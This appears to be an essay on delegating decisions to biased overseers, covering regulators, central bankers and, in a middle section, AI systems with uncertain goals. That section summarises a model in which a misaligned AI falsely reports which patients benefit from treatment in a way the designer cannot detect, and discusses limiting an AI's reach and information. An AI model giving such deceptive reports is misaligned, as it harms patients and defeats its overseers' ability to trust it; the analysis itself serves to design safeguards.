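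The claim about appointments assumes that candidates are equally able. Suppose a board with threshold t misreads every file by an amount e, too high half the time and too low the other half. The average loss is then 2.5[(t − 0.8)² + e²], if t + e is at most 1. A board that shares the principal's threshold but misreads files by 0.15 produces a loss of 0.056. A stricter board, with a threshold of 0.9, that misreads them by 0.05 produces a loss of 0.031, so the principal should appoint the stricter one. The formula gives errors of judgement and differences in threshold equal weight, so it is easy to compare a loyal candidate with a skilled one.

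Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined which assumptions the standard results depend on. Surprisingly few of the results depended on the principal disliking risk, but many depended on uncertainty being the same whichever policy the principal chooses, an assumption researchers had largely ignored.

Anesi and Seidmann found that for any intermediate bias, some less expert agent would serve the principal better than a fully informed one with the same bias. Suppose the water regulator cannot distinguish between right amounts from 0 to 0.2. In that range it would like to set 0.2, the average right amount of 0.1 plus its bias. If the ministry allows only 0.1 or amounts from just above 0.3 to 0.9, the regulator will choose 0.1, which is correct on average. The ministry's loss falls from 0.0087 to 0.0073. Given the same options, a fully informed regulator would jump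 to 0.3 whenever the right amount was between 0.1 and 0.2.

#### Few possible situations

When only a few situations are possible, the claim about appointments still holds, but the claim about discretion can fail. Suppose the pipes are in one of three equally likely conditions, for which the right amounts are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the ministry allows only those three amounts, a regulator with a bias of up to 0.25 will always choose the right one, because the next amount up is no closer to what it wants than the right amount is.

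With a bias of 0.3, the best three options are about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. With a bias of 0.4, they are 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1. The ministry prefers the less biased regulator because the ministry's average loss is then 0.002 instead of 0.02. But it gives the more biased regulator the same number of options, all of them higher. Only a larger increase in bias reduces the number of options.

The same reasoning supports ruling out compromises. In Anesi and Seidmann's example, a jury is reluctant to end a trial without a verdict. If the evidence on a murder charge is unclear, the jurors may convict on a lesser charge even though they don't think the defendant committed that offence. Judges therefore instruct them not to, so they must either acquit or convict on a charge they consider proved.

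#### Decisions that pass through a hierarchy

Principals usually delegate to organisations, and the person they appoint to lead one may not control the staff. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) models a subordinate who makes an initial decision and a boss who can change it with some effort. Suppose the principal's ideal policy is 0, the subordinate's is −0.5, and the boss will change a policy only if it is more than 0.2 from the boss's own ideal. If the boss's ideal is also 0, the subordinate chooses −0.2, the closest policy to its own ideal that the boss will leave in place. If the boss's ideal is 0.2, the subordinate has to choose 0. The principal therefore does best to appoint a boss whose views differ from its own in the opposite direction from the staff's.

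This result depends on how the boss's control works. If the boss often fails to notice the initial decision, and the boss's and subordinate's views are far apart, the principal should again choose the candidates whose views are closest to its own for both jobs. If larger changes are harder for the boss to make, the subordinate can make the boss's views irrelevant by setting an initial policy so extreme that the boss's partial correction brings it to the subordinate's ideal.

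Evidence on the ally principle is mixed. Researchers can rarely measure an agency's preferences, so they tend to test whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Jo reports that one such study, of major acts of Congress, supported the principle, while another, of state welfare programmes, found no relationship. Jo's model could explain the mixed results, because a legislature that cares about what an agency will do may delegate less to a boss it agrees with.

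#### Repeated dealings with a friend and an opponent

Some principals can influence who holds power but not decide it. A centrist party, for example, may be able to affect which of two rivals wins a ministry. Suppose the party and one rival, its friend, want a policy of 0, while the other rival, its opponent, wants 1. The party's support can move the opponent's chance of winning office between 40% and 60%. If the party always supports its friend, the opponent holds office 40% of the time, and policy is on average 0.4 from the party's ideal. But once the opponent is in office, the party can offer to support him in future as long as he sets policy at 0.5. He then holds office 60% of the time, but policy is on average only 0.3 from the party's ideal.

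The bargain works only if the opponent values office highly, thinks ahead and trusts the party to keep its promise. An opponent who has not yet held office has no policy to moderate, so the party does better by supporting its friend.

Two other reasons to choose an overseer with different goals, making a promise credible and getting more effort, have later sections of their own.

### Overrides

A right to overrule can restrain an overseer even if the principal never uses it. Suppose the ministry can tell when the water regulator has set the wrong amount, but reversing the decision takes time and political effort, which the ministry counts as a loss of 0.0025. It will step in only if letting the decision stand would cause it a greater loss, so the regulator can overshoot by at most 0.05 without being overruled. The regulator stops there, and the ministry's loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. If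 the ministry counted the time and effort as a loss of more than 0.01, the threat would have no effect.

When a principal can overrule an overseer, the overseer gets its way in ordinary cases, but the principal's priorities count for more when the stakes are high. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* describes a 1992 model by Lohmann in which the government can overrule, at some loss to itself, a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. The banker responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. Suppose the government wants shocks fully offset, the bank would rather offset 60% of each, and the government will overrule the bank if it leaves more than 1 unit of a shock unaddressed. After a shock of 2, the bank's preferred response leaves only 0.8, so it does as it likes. After a shock of 5, it has to offset at least 4, or 80%,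 to avoid being overruled.

These examples assume that the principal can judge whether a decision was wrong. A veto is much less useful when the principal doesn't know the facts. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* concludes that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because the overseer begins to propose whatever the principal will accept, so its proposals reveal less about the facts.

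A principal can also set the goals itself and delegate only the means. Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to set final goals, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach them. When they wrote, New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government specified its goals precisely. This arrangement limits the effect of the weights the overseer gives to different goals only if the principal states how to trade off its goals, which Ofwat's official guidance largely failed to do.

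### Requiring one approval or two

A principal can appoint two overseers and require both to approve, or allow either to approve alone. If both read the files perfectly, the stricter threshold applies when both must approve, and the more lenient one applies when either can. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, the principal in the licensing example would require both, for a loss of 0.025 instead of 0.1.

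Having two overseers is more useful when overseers make mistakes. Suppose each approves 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the average cost per product, again counting 4 for approving an unsafe product and 1 for blocking a safe one.

| Rule | Safe products approved | Unsafe products approved | Cost if 80% of products are safe | Cost if 95% are safe |
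|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 90% | 20% | 0.240 | 0.135 |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | 0.184 | 0.189 |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% | 0.296 | 0.082 |

Requiring both approvals is better when fewer than about 88% of products are safe, and accepting either one is better above that. A principal who requires a second approval without checking what share of submissions are sound may therefore make matters worse.

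The calculation holds only if the overseers make mistakes independently. If both overseers misread the same files, the second one adds nothing. A panel of AI judges with similar weights has the same problem.

The calculation also ignores how overseers respond to the rule. Garfagnini and colleagues point out that when both parties must approve, one party's vote to approve matters only if the other also approves, so an agent who leans towards approval can be less careful. They compare three arrangements for a principal who has some evidence of its own. Asking the agent for advice works best. Letting the agent decide when the principal's evidence is inconclusive comes second, because the agent then knows that its decision is final. Requiring both to approve works worst.

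### Delegating to an AI system with uncertain goals

The calculations so far assume that the principal knows the overseer's weights, but it may have only a rough idea of an AI evaluator's weights. Suppose a developer considering whether to let an AI system license products thinks the system's threshold is either 0.8 or 0.5. The expected extra loss is 0.225 multiplied by the probability that the threshold is 0.5, so delegation is better than a ban if that probability is below 44%. Uncertainty adds to the expected loss even when the system's threshold is right on average. A system equally likely to have a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9 has an expected extra loss of 0.025, the same as one known to use 0.9.

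Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, generalise this kind of comparison. They argue that a principal should consider together how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach (the decisions and actions available to it).

They distinguish between delegating whatever decision comes up and delegating only decisions of a particular kind. The first is rational only under very demanding conditions. Even if the system shares the principal's values, she must trust it totally, which means that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the system must rank any two actions as she would once she knew its beliefs and values. The safety board with a threshold of 0.9 fails this test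 because its ranking differs from the principal's for products between 0.8 and 0.9, even though the loss from using the board is only a quarter of the loss from a ban.

To delegate a particular kind of decision, the principal needs only to expect better results from the system than from deciding herself. Herrmann and colleagues show how access to more options can make delegation worthwhile, using the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and values. Each faces a random box from those they can access and opens it if the expected payoff is at least zero. Under this rule, Alice's three boxes are worth 2, 0 and 0 on average. Bob can access the same three and two others, worth 2.5 and 5. Alice expects about 0.67 per box and Bob expects 1.9, so she would gain from delegating to him even if he kept 1 from each box for himself.

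Greater reach can also make delegation much worse, because the delegate may have harmful options that the principal never had. An AI judge that only scores answers has less reach than one whose scores also determine how the next model is trained, so evidence that the first is safe to rely on doesn't settle whether the second is.

The framework requires the principal to assign probabilities to the system's values and to the situations it will face, and these probabilities may be little better than guesses. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error which agent does better, but they note that this approach becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

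#### Limiting the cases an AI system can affect

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI system that either shares the designer's goals or has opposite goals. The designer must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. Treating a patient who would benefit is worth 1, treating one who wouldn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows that 40% of patients would benefit, but not which ones, so without help the designer treats nobody.

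Now suppose the designer gives the system a patient attribute that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the benefit of treatment. In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the system reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the system falsely reports that two-thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller group would. The designer can't detect the false report because it matches the known total of 40%, so the designer treats the whole 60% group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer would need to be more than 60% confident of the best case before using the system.

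The designer can limit the damage by choosing which information to reveal to the system. If only 25% of patients would benefit, and the system receives an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause mistaken treatment of at most 1% of patients. It can't plausibly claim that most of the other 99% would benefit, because the designer knows the base rate. This protection disappears when about half of all patients would benefit, because the system can then make a believable case for treating either group. A principal should therefore check how well it knows the base rate before relying on this limit.

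Fudenberg and Liang find that as designers worry more about the worst case, they should stop using the system first for groups where treatment nearly always or hardly ever works, and last for groups where it works about half the time.

A principal may also know the direction of a system's bias but not its size. He and colleagues found that the random rule designed for the largest possible bias still gives the best worst-case guarantee. However, Garfagnini and colleagues cite earlier work by Ottaviani, which found that uncertainty about the bias can make advice better than delegation in Sobel and Crawford's setting. The two results concern different questions, since He and colleagues let the principal design limits in advance and judge them by the worst case. A principal who can't set reliable limits has more reason to keep an AI system in an advisory role.

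### A checklist for setting authority

1. Estimate what would happen without the overseer. A principal who would otherwise block everything should compare the overseer with that, not with perfect decisions.
2. Estimate the overseer's weights and its errors separately, then add up what both would cost. Reject a loyal candidate if a more accurate one with somewhat different weights would cost less.
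3. Find out who else shapes the decisions. If staff make the first choice and are hard to correct, consider a leader who leans the other way.
4. For yes-or-no decisions, keep the final say if there is time to read the recommendations. For graded decisions, delegate within limits unless the overseer's bias is large compared with the principal's own uncertainty.
5. Place the limit on the side towards which the overseer leans, at the average right decision among the cases it will affect. If only a few situations are possible, consider removing the compromises between them.
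6. Decide who may overrule the overseer, and make sure that they can learn the facts. Make an override expensive enough to be rare but cheap enough to be a believable threat.
7. Before adding a second overseer, check that the two make different mistakes and estimate the share of sound cases. Then choose whether both must approve or either may.
8. If an AI system's goals are uncertain, limit the share of cases it can affect and check a sample of its decisions before extending its authority. Repeat the assessment whenever it gains access to new information or new actions.

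## Appointing a stricter or more lenient overseer to make a promise credible

The ministry's difficulty in promising to leave the water regulator's decisions alone is a commitment problem, in which a principal would gain from a promise that it will later have reason to break. People who foresee this ignore the promise, so the principal loses the benefit.

A principal can make a promise more credible by handing the decision to an overseer whose priorities give it less reason to break the promise. This is an exception to the ally principle, because the principal does better with an overseer who disagrees with it in the right direction. Economists developed the idea for central banks and later applied it to regulators.

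### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to believe

Employers and workers usually agree wages in advance, so they have to guess how fast prices will rise. If prices rise faster than they guessed, real wages fall, and firms hire more people and produce more. A central bank that wants more output can therefore create unexpected inflation after wages are set.

Suppose society's loss is

π² + λ(x − k)²,

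where π is inflation, x is output measured from the level the economy can sustain, k is the output society would like, and λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Output equals surprise inflation plus a shock:

x = π − πᵉ + ε.

Here πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages, and ε is a shock that averages zero and arrives afterward. To keep the arithmetic simple, let λ, k and the variance of ε all equal 1.

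If the bank promises zero inflation in a year without a shock, and everyone believes it, keeping the promise gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1. Raising inflation to 0.5 would also raise output to 0.5 and reduce the loss to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a bank that shares society's weights will break the promise. Workers who see this coming will expect 0.5, but the bank would then choose 0.75, and if they expected 0.75 it would choose 0.875. Expectations are correct only when inflation is 1. Output is then 0 again, but the loss is 2 instead of 1. Economists call this extra inflation, which does not raise output, an inflation bias.

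The economist Robert Hall, commenting on a paper by Debelle and Fischer, compared a central bank to a judge sentencing an offender. The sentence can't deter a crime that has already happened, so the judge is lenient, even though a reputation for leniency encourages crime.

A law requiring zero inflation in all circumstances would remove the bias but also stop the bank from cushioning recessions. With shocks included, the expected loss under this rule is 2, compared with 2.5 for a bank free to act on society's weights. The ideal would be a believable promise to keep inflation at zero on average while offsetting half of each shock, for a loss of 1.5. But nobody can write down in advance how a bank should respond to every possible event. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, gives the example of Milton Friedman, who wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money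 supply but did not foresee that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money extremely unstable.

### Rogoff's conservative banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes appointing a central banker who cares less about output, relative to inflation, than society does. The banker would be free to respond to events instead of being bound by a rule.

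1. The banker takes expected inflation as given and minimises π² + w(x − 1)². The best choice is π = w(πᵉ + 1 − ε)/(1 + w).
2. Workers know w, so they expect the average of this choice. Setting the shock to zero and π equal to πᵉ gives πᵉ = w.
3. Actual inflation is therefore w − wε/(1 + w), and output is ε/(1 + w).
4. Society judges the outcome by its own weights, so its expected loss is 1 + w² + (1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

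The first term, 1, is the loss from output averaging 0 when society wants 1, and no choice of banker can change it. The second term, w², is the loss from average inflation, and the last is the loss from shocks.

| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total, including the fixed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (society's weight) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
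| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| 0 (ignores output) | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

(The middle row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

A banker who puts the same weight on output as society does (w = 1) handles shocks exactly as society would want, so a slightly stricter one handles them almost as well. Reducing w from 1 to 0.9 adds less than 0.002 to the loss from shocks but cuts the loss from average inflation by 0.19. A banker who ignores output (w = 0) delivers zero inflation on average, and a little inflation does little harm because the loss depends on its square. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss from inflation and cuts the loss from shocks by 0.165. The best weight therefore lies between 0 and 1, where w(1 + w)³ = 1 − w, which gives a w of about 0.31. This banker cares about three times as much about inflation, relative to output, as society does.

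How strict the banker should be depends on the strength of the temptation to create surprise inflation and the size of the shocks. If society were content with the output the economy can sustain, k would be 0, the temptation would disappear, and the best banker would again share society's weights. If the variance of shocks were 4 instead of 1, the best weight on output would rise to 0.53, and a banker who ignored output would produce a loss of 5, compared with 4 from a banker with society's weights. Using Rogoff's model, Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018), in *Conservative Central Banks*, calculated that a central banker should be almost twice as averse to inflation as society. In economies with more volatile output, including many developing countries, the banker should still be stricter than society, but by less.

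### A regulator who lets firms keep some profit

Regulators of firms can face a commitment problem that calls for a more lenient overseer. If an efficient firm reveals its low costs, the regulator may set it harder terms next time, so the firm has reason to hide its efficiency. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Evans and colleagues cite Litwack's argument that this effect, combined with the difficulty of coordinating production, may have significantly damaged Soviet productivity.

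In their model, a regulator buys a project from the same firm in each of two periods. The firm's cost before any effort to reduce it is 1 if the firm is efficient and 1.5 if it is not. Effort e cuts the cost by e and costs the firm e²/2, so the ideal effort is 1. The regulator sees the final cost, but can't tell how much of it is due to efficiency and how much to effort. It reimburses the cost and adds a fee.

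In the second period, a regulator that knows the firm is efficient can insist on a final cost of 0 and pay a fee of 0.5, which just covers the firm's effort. If the firm has passed itself off as inefficient, the regulator pays the same fee but asks for a final cost of only 0.5. The firm can achieve that with half the effort, which costs it 0.125, and keep 0.375 as profit. It will therefore reveal its efficiency in the first period only if the regulator pays it an extra 0.375 then, or about 0.36 if the firm discounts the future by 5%.

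A promise not to use the information would solve the problem, but the regulator would have good reason to break it once it learned that the firm was efficient. Evans and colleagues assume that the regulator can't make binding promises, but that the government can commit to one regulator for both periods. The government then chooses how much weight the regulator puts on the firm's profit. In their baseline case, the government itself gives profit a weight of 1, valuing it as much as consumers' money. Because the taxes that fund profit also distort the economy, such a government would leave no profit to a firm it knew to be efficient.

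Suppose the government appoints a regulator who values a unit of the firm's profit at 1.4. In the baseline case, when total payments to the firm are T, one more unit costs taxpayers and the economy 1 + T/2. This regulator lets a firm it knows to be efficient earn 0.3 in the second period, because T is then 0.8 and another unit would cost 1.4. The firm now gives up only 0.075 by revealing that it is efficient, and the extra payment needed in the first period falls from 0.36 to 0.07. The firm believes it will keep the 0.3 because the regulator will want to pay it then.

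The firm's total profit hardly changes, because it gets back in the second period what it loses in the first. The public still gains, because the harm from taxes rises with the square of the payment, so two moderate payments do less damage than a large one followed by a small one. Inefficient firms also make more effort in the first period, because a pro-industry regulator asks more of them. A regulator who dislikes paying profit asks for little effort, so that an efficient firm has less to gain by posing as an inefficient one. In the baseline case, the smaller early payment also removes any temptation for an inefficient firm to pose as an efficient one, take the money and turn down the second-period terms.

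#### When leniency helps

Appointing a more lenient regulator helps only if the regulator is lenient enough. In the baseline case, a regulator who puts a weight of between 1 and 1.25 on profit would still leave an efficient firm with no profit in the second period. The extra payment needed to get the firm to reveal its type therefore stays the same, while the regulator is more generous in other ways, so the public ends up slightly worse off. The benefits begin above 1.25, peak at about 1.45 and then fall sharply. The firm must also care enough about the future. In the baseline case, a discount factor above 0.5 ensures that the efficient firm's first-period profit falls as the regulator becomes more lenient within the useful range.

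Evans and colleagues simulated how much a well-chosen regulator would improve on one who shared the government's weights. They measured the improvement as a share of the gap between the outcome under the regulator who shared those weights and the outcome the government would get if it knew each firm's type.

| Case | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Baseline, discount factor of 0.95 | About 15% |
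| Five years between reviews, discount factor of 0.77 | About 10% |
| Short contract followed by a long one, discount factor of 2 | Over 20% |
| Baseline, but the government values profit at 1.2 | Almost 40% |
| Baseline, but the government values profit at 0.4 | None |

The comparison is demanding because even a regulator who could keep promises would not know the firm's type at the start. The gains are modest, though, and come from a simulated economy with two kinds of firm. An egalitarian government, which objects most to leaving firms with profit, gains nothing by appointing a lenient regulator.

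The arrangement is also easy to abuse. In *Delegation and the Ratchet Effect*, an earlier version of the same analysis, Currie, Levine and Rickman (1999) warn that an excessively pro-industry regulator reduces welfare. The later paper adds that the line between a usefully pro-industry regulator and one whom the industry has captured may be thin. A government that wants the benefit therefore needs a reason for leniency that it can state in advance, such as a particular promise to let firms keep the gains from cutting costs. Currie and colleagues also mention a proposal to limit terms so that regulators can't later take advantage of what firms reveal early on, but this would conflict with their own remedy, which needs the same regulator to stay for both periods.

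### Which way the overseer should lean

In each case, the useful bias runs against the temptation. Central banks are tempted to inflate, so society wants a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The buyer of a firm's services is tempted to demand harsher terms once the firm has revealed its private information, so the government wants a regulator who dislikes doing that. The same could apply to the water company, whose regulator might promise prices high enough to pay for new pipes and then cut them once the company has buried the pipes and can't recover the money. Evans and colleagues report that two of them, working with Stern, found in an earlier model that delegation can help correct this kind of underinvestment.

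They also describe a 1992 study of environmental regulation by Spulber and Besanko. A regulator who can commit to a pollution standard sets it first, and the industry chooses its output in response. If the regulator can't commit, neither side moves first, and each chooses its best response to the other. The legislature has no reason to appoint a regulator who disagrees with it when the regulator can commit. Otherwise, the legislature may prefer a regulator who gives the industry's profits more or less weight than it does, because it can commit to a person even when it can't commit to a standard.

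Chang (2022), in *Should Central Banks Have an Inequality Objective?*, models an economy in which people save in money and some save more than others. Surprise inflation takes most from the largest savers, so a central bank that wants to reduce inequality has an additional reason to create it. Savers anticipate this and hold less money, and society ends up with too much inflation. Chang finds that even a society that cares a great deal about equality should choose a central banker who gives it less weight than society does, though the banker may still give it some. The model is very simple, with two periods and money as the only asset, so it is weak evidence about what an actual central bank's mandate should contain. It does show that an overseer's sympathy for one of the principal's own goals can make a promise unbelievable, so a principal should identify what would tempt the overseer to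 break the promise before choosing the direction of the overseer's bias.

### Paying the banker instead

A conservative banker responds too little to shocks. In the worked example, this raises the loss from shocks from the ideal 0.50 to 0.64, and some average inflation remains. In the early 1990s, Carl Walsh showed that a contract could avoid both problems. As Debelle and Fischer explain, the government appoints a banker who shares society's weights and deducts an amount proportional to inflation from the banker's pay.

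In the example, the right deduction is worth 2 to the banker for each percentage point of inflation, so the banker minimises π² + (x − 1)² + 2π. The best choice is π = (πᵉ − ε)/2, and πᵉ is 0 because workers expect the average. Inflation is −ε/2, so the bank offsets half of every shock, and the loss is the ideal 1.5. The contract works because the temptation to inflate is equally strong whatever the shock, so a fixed penalty per point of inflation cancels it without changing how the banker weighs a recession against rising prices. Hall preferred this approach for the same reason he doubted the value of tough judges, who might convict the innocent.

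The deduction has to suit the banker's preferences. If a government appointed the conservative banker with a weight of 0.31 and also imposed the full deduction, average inflation would be about −0.69 and the loss about 2.1 instead of 1.73. Debelle and Fischer warn of a similar danger if the government doesn't know the banker's weights, because a banker whose pay rises as inflation falls may push inflation below what society wants. They also note that the penalty may in practice be dismissal. Dismissal is all or nothing, so it can only roughly imitate a penalty that rises steadily with inflation.

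Giving the banker a lower target can have the same effect as a deduction. If society wants zero inflation and tells a like-minded banker to aim for −1, the banker's temptation to inflate brings average inflation back to zero, and in this simple example the loss is again 1.5. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, considers such targets much easier to implement than contracts, even though inflation may exceed them on average. In a harder setting, where the target has to change with the state of the economy, he finds that the target removes the inflation bias but leaves inflation too variable, and that also appointing a conservative banker corrects this.

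In *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, Beetsma and Jensen find that contracts work better than targets when the government is unsure how the central banker weighs policy goals. A Bank of England paper, *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, reaches the same conclusion, because this uncertainty makes inflation more variable under a target than under a contract. Beetsma and Jensen find that combining the two works best, but the uncertainty still amplifies the effect of shocks.

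A conservative banker can still help alongside these tools. In Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997), *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, wage setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign contracts, so the inflation bias varies from year to year. Suppose that workers in the example already know of a coming downturn that will lower output by 0.5. The banker will be more tempted than usual to inflate, and a fixed deduction of 2 cancels only the usual temptation. Workers therefore expect inflation of 0.5 and allow for it in their wages, so it doesn't raise output. A banker who puts half as much weight on output as society does, with a deduction adjusted to match, would produce inflation of only 0.25. A deduction that changed with every forecast would do better still, but Herrendorf and Lockwood's case for the conservative banker applies when the government can't write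 such a contract.

### Can the principal keep its promise to the overseer?

All these remedies assume that the government will leave the banker in place, or enforce the contract, when surprise inflation becomes tempting. Bennett McCallum disputes this in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argues that if the central bank can't commit itself alone, it can't do so together with the government either, so a contract between them only relocates the problem. A government that would welcome some surprise inflation would not want to fine its banker for producing it.

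The worked example shows roughly how much the government could gain by dismissing the conservative banker. Suppose workers have set their wages expecting the banker's inflation rate of 0.31. In a year without a shock, a government that dismissed the banker and set policy by society's weights would raise inflation to about 0.65 and reduce that year's loss by 0.24. After a shock of −2, dismissal would reduce the loss by about 1.5. The delay, legal trouble or embarrassment of dismissal therefore has to outweigh these gains. If dismissal is too easy, workers will expect the government to take over, and average inflation will go back up.

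Rogoff recalls that referees raised much the same objection to his original paper, calling an independent central bank a superficial veil that the government could strip away whenever convenient. He answers that an independent institution creates friction, which may be enough to make independence meaningful. Legal protection adds to that friction, which is why the US Supreme Court's decision to uphold the removal protections of Federal Reserve governors matters. Another reply, *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, accepts McCallum's argument only where new information would not change the best policy. Where a country has to trade credibility against flexibility, delegation does improve credibility. A constitution can sensibly protect a central bank for decades, but it can't sensibly specify interest rates.

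McCallum's objection is therefore right about what delegation requires, but too strong if it means that delegation achieves nothing. A government may find it much harder to abolish an institution in public than to let inflation drift upwards. How much harder varies between countries. The worked example suggests that a principal should check whether the protection would hold in a deep recession, when the government would gain most from breaking it.

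#### Is there a bias to correct?

McCallum also doubts that a sensible central bank would have an inflation bias. In his commentary in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, he accepts that central bankers would like unemployment to be lower than the economy can sustain. But he thinks they understand that trying to achieve this with inflation is fruitless on average, so they don't try. They can still respond to shocks. In the worked example, such a banker would offset half of each shock, never attempt surprise inflation, and achieve the ideal loss of 1.5 without unusual weights or a contract.

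The weakness of this view is that the banker always gains from surprise inflation once wages are set. The view is plausible for a banker who expects to be in the job for years and values a reputation, but much less so for one who soon faces an election or reappointment. McCallum later pointed to the same difference in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), which observes that looser policy starts to raise output and employment within two or three months, while inflation follows after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore tend to choose too much inflation. On this account, the central banker needs independence and a longer time horizon, but does not need to care more about inflation than society does. A principal who accepts this would offer long terms and protection from daily political pressure, and appoint someone with an ordinary level of concern about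 inflation.

### Evidence on central bank independence and inflation

In the classic cross-country studies of the early 1990s, researchers scored central banks on legal independence, using features such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank has to lend to the government, and compared the scores with average inflation. Debelle and Fischer report that among industrialised countries, greater independence went with lower inflation over ten-year periods. The relationship disappeared once researchers added developing countries. In this wider group, frequent changes of governor, which went with higher inflation and slower growth, were a better predictor than legal independence, perhaps because the law is a poor guide to practice in some of these countries.

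These scores don't separate independence from strictness. Many are higher if the bank has a legal duty to put stable prices first, which Debelle and Fischer say makes the link with low inflation almost a tautology. They therefore split one index into three parts and compared each with inflation in 17 industrialised countries. Inflation was most closely related to a statutory goal of monetary stability and to the bank's freedom to set interest rates and refuse to finance the government. Rules on appointments and relations with the government had no significant relationship with inflation. The sample was very small, and when all three parts were in the same regression, the estimated effect of the statutory goal was about as large as its standard error. The result is at least as consistent with the effect of a mandate or contract as with that of appointing a conservative central banker, and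 none of these indices measure how much weight the appointee personally gives to inflation.

Rogoff's model also predicts that output varies more under a stricter central banker. The evidence on this is mixed. Countries with more independent central banks did not have slower or more variable growth, and countries with more stable inflation tended to have more stable growth as well. Debelle and Fischer suspect that this is because some countries suffer smaller shocks and have more capable policymakers. They also found that output losses in recessions were larger in countries with more independent central banks. In the early 1980s, for example, Germany lost 3.56% of a year's output for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation, compared with 1.83% in the United States, although Germany's central bank had the stronger reputation for fighting inflation.

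The main dispute is over whether central bank independence causes low inflation. A country whose people hate inflation may both create an independent central bank and keep inflation low by other means. Debelle and Fischer take this possibility seriously, and Posen argued in 1993 that independence results from a country's preference for commitment. Peter Hall attributed Germany's low inflation at least as much to industry-wide wage bargaining as to central bank independence. But Havrilesky and Granato found that measures of organised labour's power, left-leaning government and the size of the public sector did not explain inflation once they took independence into account. Their finding weakens one alternative explanation, but they did not measure the public's dislike of inflation.

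In his 2021 essay, Rogoff uses changes over time as evidence. In 1985 very few countries had meaningfully independent central banks, and as late as 1992 inflation exceeded 40% in 45 countries. Independence then spread across much of the world, and by 2019 the International Monetary Fund forecast inflation of 1.6% in advanced economies. He accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but argues from the timing of each country's success that independence mattered by far the most. Timing within countries is better evidence than a single comparison between them, because a lasting national dislike of inflation can't explain a sudden fall. But governments often make their central banks independent when they have just decided to bring inflation down, and they usually change other policies too. The fall in inflation could then come partly from that decision, and the timing would look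 the same.

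## Appointing a partisan overseer to get more effort and better information

Bias can make an overseer work harder, as well as making a promise believable. Someone who cares unusually strongly about clean air will put more effort into finding unregulated pollutants. She will also tend to regulate them more tightly than the principal would like, so the principal has to decide how much excess strictness the extra discoveries are worth. "Partisan" here means giving one side of a question more weight than the principal does, whether or not the overseer belongs to a political party.

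### Why a zealot finds more problems

*Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2012) models a president who appoints an agency head. The agency searches for harms worth regulating, such as an uncontrolled pollutant, and sets a rule for each one it finds. The president can see how much a candidate cares about the benefits of regulation, but she can't pay for the right amount of effort, perhaps because effort and results are hard to measure.

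In a simple version, a rule of stringency s brings a benefit of s and costs society s²/2. An agency that weights benefits by k and costs by 1 values the rule at ks − s²/2, so it chooses s = k. The president weights both by 1, so she would choose s = 1, which is worth 0.5 to her.

Bubb and Warren allow for many kinds of search cost. Suppose the cost is e²/2, where e is the number of harms the agency expects to find in a year.

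1. The agency knows that it will set s = k, so each find is worth k²/2 to it.
2. It searches until one more find would cost as much as it is worth, which gives e = k²/2.
3. Each find is worth k − k²/2 to the president, so her total payoff is (k²/2)(k − k²/2).

When the agency's weight, k, is 1, the same as the president's, it finds 0.5 harms a year and her payoff is 0.25. Raising k to 1.1 increases the number of finds by 21% and lowers the value of each to her by only 1%, because her loss from a strict rule grows with the square of its distance from the rule she wants. Her payoff is highest, at 0.42, when k is 1.5. When k is 2, the agency finds four times as many harms as when k is 1, but its rules are so strict that their costs cancel out their benefits, and her payoff is zero.

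### Adding a reviewer

American presidents also have their own reviewer, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the White House that examines significant rules from executive agencies before they take effect. In 2011 OIRA stopped the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from tightening the limit on ozone. President Obama had appointed a self-described environmentalist to run the EPA and an advocate of cost-benefit analysis to run OIRA.

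Suppose a reviewer who shares the president's weights sets every final rule at s = 1. The agency now values each find at k − 0.5, so it looks for k − 0.5 of them.

| Agency's weight | Finds without review | Value of each to the president | Her payoff | Finds with review | Value of each to the president | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
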